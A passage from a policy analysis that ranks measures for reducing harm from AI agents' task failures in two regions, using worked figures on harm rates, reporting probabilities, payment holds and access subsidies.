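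Feedback panels are slower to prevent harm. A panel might show that 80% of people in B want an agent to ask before it pays anyone, but harm falls only if the developer changes the agent's settings to require this. A panel is most useful just before a developer chooses a default, and least useful when the problem is that an agent can't operate the local bank's website.

### Ranking the measures for Region B

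The next table shows how many harmful failures each change would prevent per week. It starts from 10,000 a week in A and 9,000 in B, and assumes that A's use and both harm rates otherwise stay the same.

| Change | At current use | If B's use grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Developers halve the errors that A and B have in common | 8,000 (5,000 in A and 3,000 in B) | 20,000 (5,000 in A and 15,000 in B) |
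| Halve the harm rate in A | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Halve the harm rate in B | 4,500 | 22,500 |
| Remove half of the extra errors that occur only in B | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Raise B's reporting probability from 0.1% to 0.5% | None directly | None directly |

At current use, work with the developers prevents the most harm, even though some of the benefit goes to A. Halving the harm rate in B would prevent more once B's use reaches 3.3 times its current level, matching A's 100 million tasks a week. If B's use doubles every year, that will take about 21 months. Planners of a programme that needs two years to set up should therefore use the forecast, because they would choose the wrong option if they relied on current figures.

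B's users fail to catch or reverse 20% of serious errors in time. Reducing that share to 10% would be one way to halve B's harm rate. Banks could hold payments made by agents for an hour so that customers have time to cancel them. Developers could send a warning in the user's own language before an agent deletes anything. These safeguards work whatever caused the error, so banks and developers can introduce them without first diagnosing every fault.

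Costs can change the order of priorities. If halving the harm rate costs twice as much in B as in A, B becomes the better investment only after its use has grown about 2.2 times. Developers' costs matter less to a government in B, because it can press for a fix that the developer pays for.

Better reporting prevents harm only by helping someone act sooner. If a regulator acts after ten reports of the same fault, about 10,000 failures occur before the tenth report when the reporting probability is 0.1%, and about 2,000 when it is 0.5%. The better channel therefore prevents roughly 8,000 failures per fault, however many people use agents, as long as someone then fixes the fault. Halving B's harm rate would prevent 234,000 failures a year at current use. To prevent as many, the better channel would have to speed up the discovery of about 29 faults a year, or nearly 150 after fivefold growth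 in use.

A reporting channel is therefore a reasonable early investment only for a regulator who can get faults fixed. Reading forty-five reports a week instead of nine would also take more staff. The money should cover someone to investigate the reports and contact the developer, as well as the submission form.

Access subsidies need a different test, because ranking policies by failures prevented would put a ban on agents first. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription covers 10 tasks a week. Each task then costs about 46 cents, so an agent has to save someone who earns $2 an hour about 14 minutes per task to be worth the price. If a harmful failure costs the user $50 on average, B's harm rate adds only 1.5 cents per task. On these figures, the value of a subsidy depends far more on how much time agents save than on how often they fail. That supports the World Bank's case for access, but the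 average doesn't show the severe losses of the few people who lose a month's savings, and it leaves out harm to people who never chose to use an agent.

For a government in Region B with a small budget, a reasonable order would be:

1. Fix official websites and arrange for people to cancel agents' payments, since both help without a new law or a developer's cooperation.
2. Set up a small monitoring panel, and test agents on the most important local services.
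3. Open a reporting channel, and share its findings with developers and neighbouring countries.
4. Ask developers for staged releases once the panel can detect a bad version.
5. Subsidise access for groups in which trials show that agents save enough time.

Tool monitoring and feedback panels could start at any point if another country or an international body shared the cost. A government that expected little growth in agent use would have good reason to stop after the first step and rely on fixes made elsewhere.

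### Errors that would mislead a regulator

The most damaging error would be to treat a successful policy as a failure. Suppose Region B halves its harm rate and raises its reporting probability from 0.1% to 0.5% in the same year. Harmful failures fall from 9,000 to 4,500 a week, but recorded failures rise from 9 to about 23. A minister who saw only the records might cancel the policy. If B's use also grew fivefold, harmful failures would rise to 2.5 times their original number, but recorded failures would rise to 12.5 times theirs, or about 113 a week. The monitoring panel guards against this error because it measures the harm rate separately.

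A funder who chose priorities from current records would make a different mistake and might give A eleven times as much money as B, although A has only about 11% more harm.

The ranking also assumes that B's harm rate stays at 3 in 10,000 as use grows, but better agents could lower it and inexperienced users could raise it. Even if it fell to A's level of 1 in 10,000, fivefold growth would leave B with 15,000 harmful failures a week, and halving B's failures would still prevent more harm than halving A's 10,000. The choice between the two regions therefore depends little on this assumption. The choice between working in B and working with developers is more sensitive to it, because that choice depends on how much of B's harm comes from causes that both regions share.

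Finally, counting failures treats them all as equally serious. If losing $50 does four times as much damage to someone in B as to someone in A, halving B's harm rate becomes the better choice even without any growth in use. A regulator could compare the damage by asking people who lost money to an agent what they had to go without.
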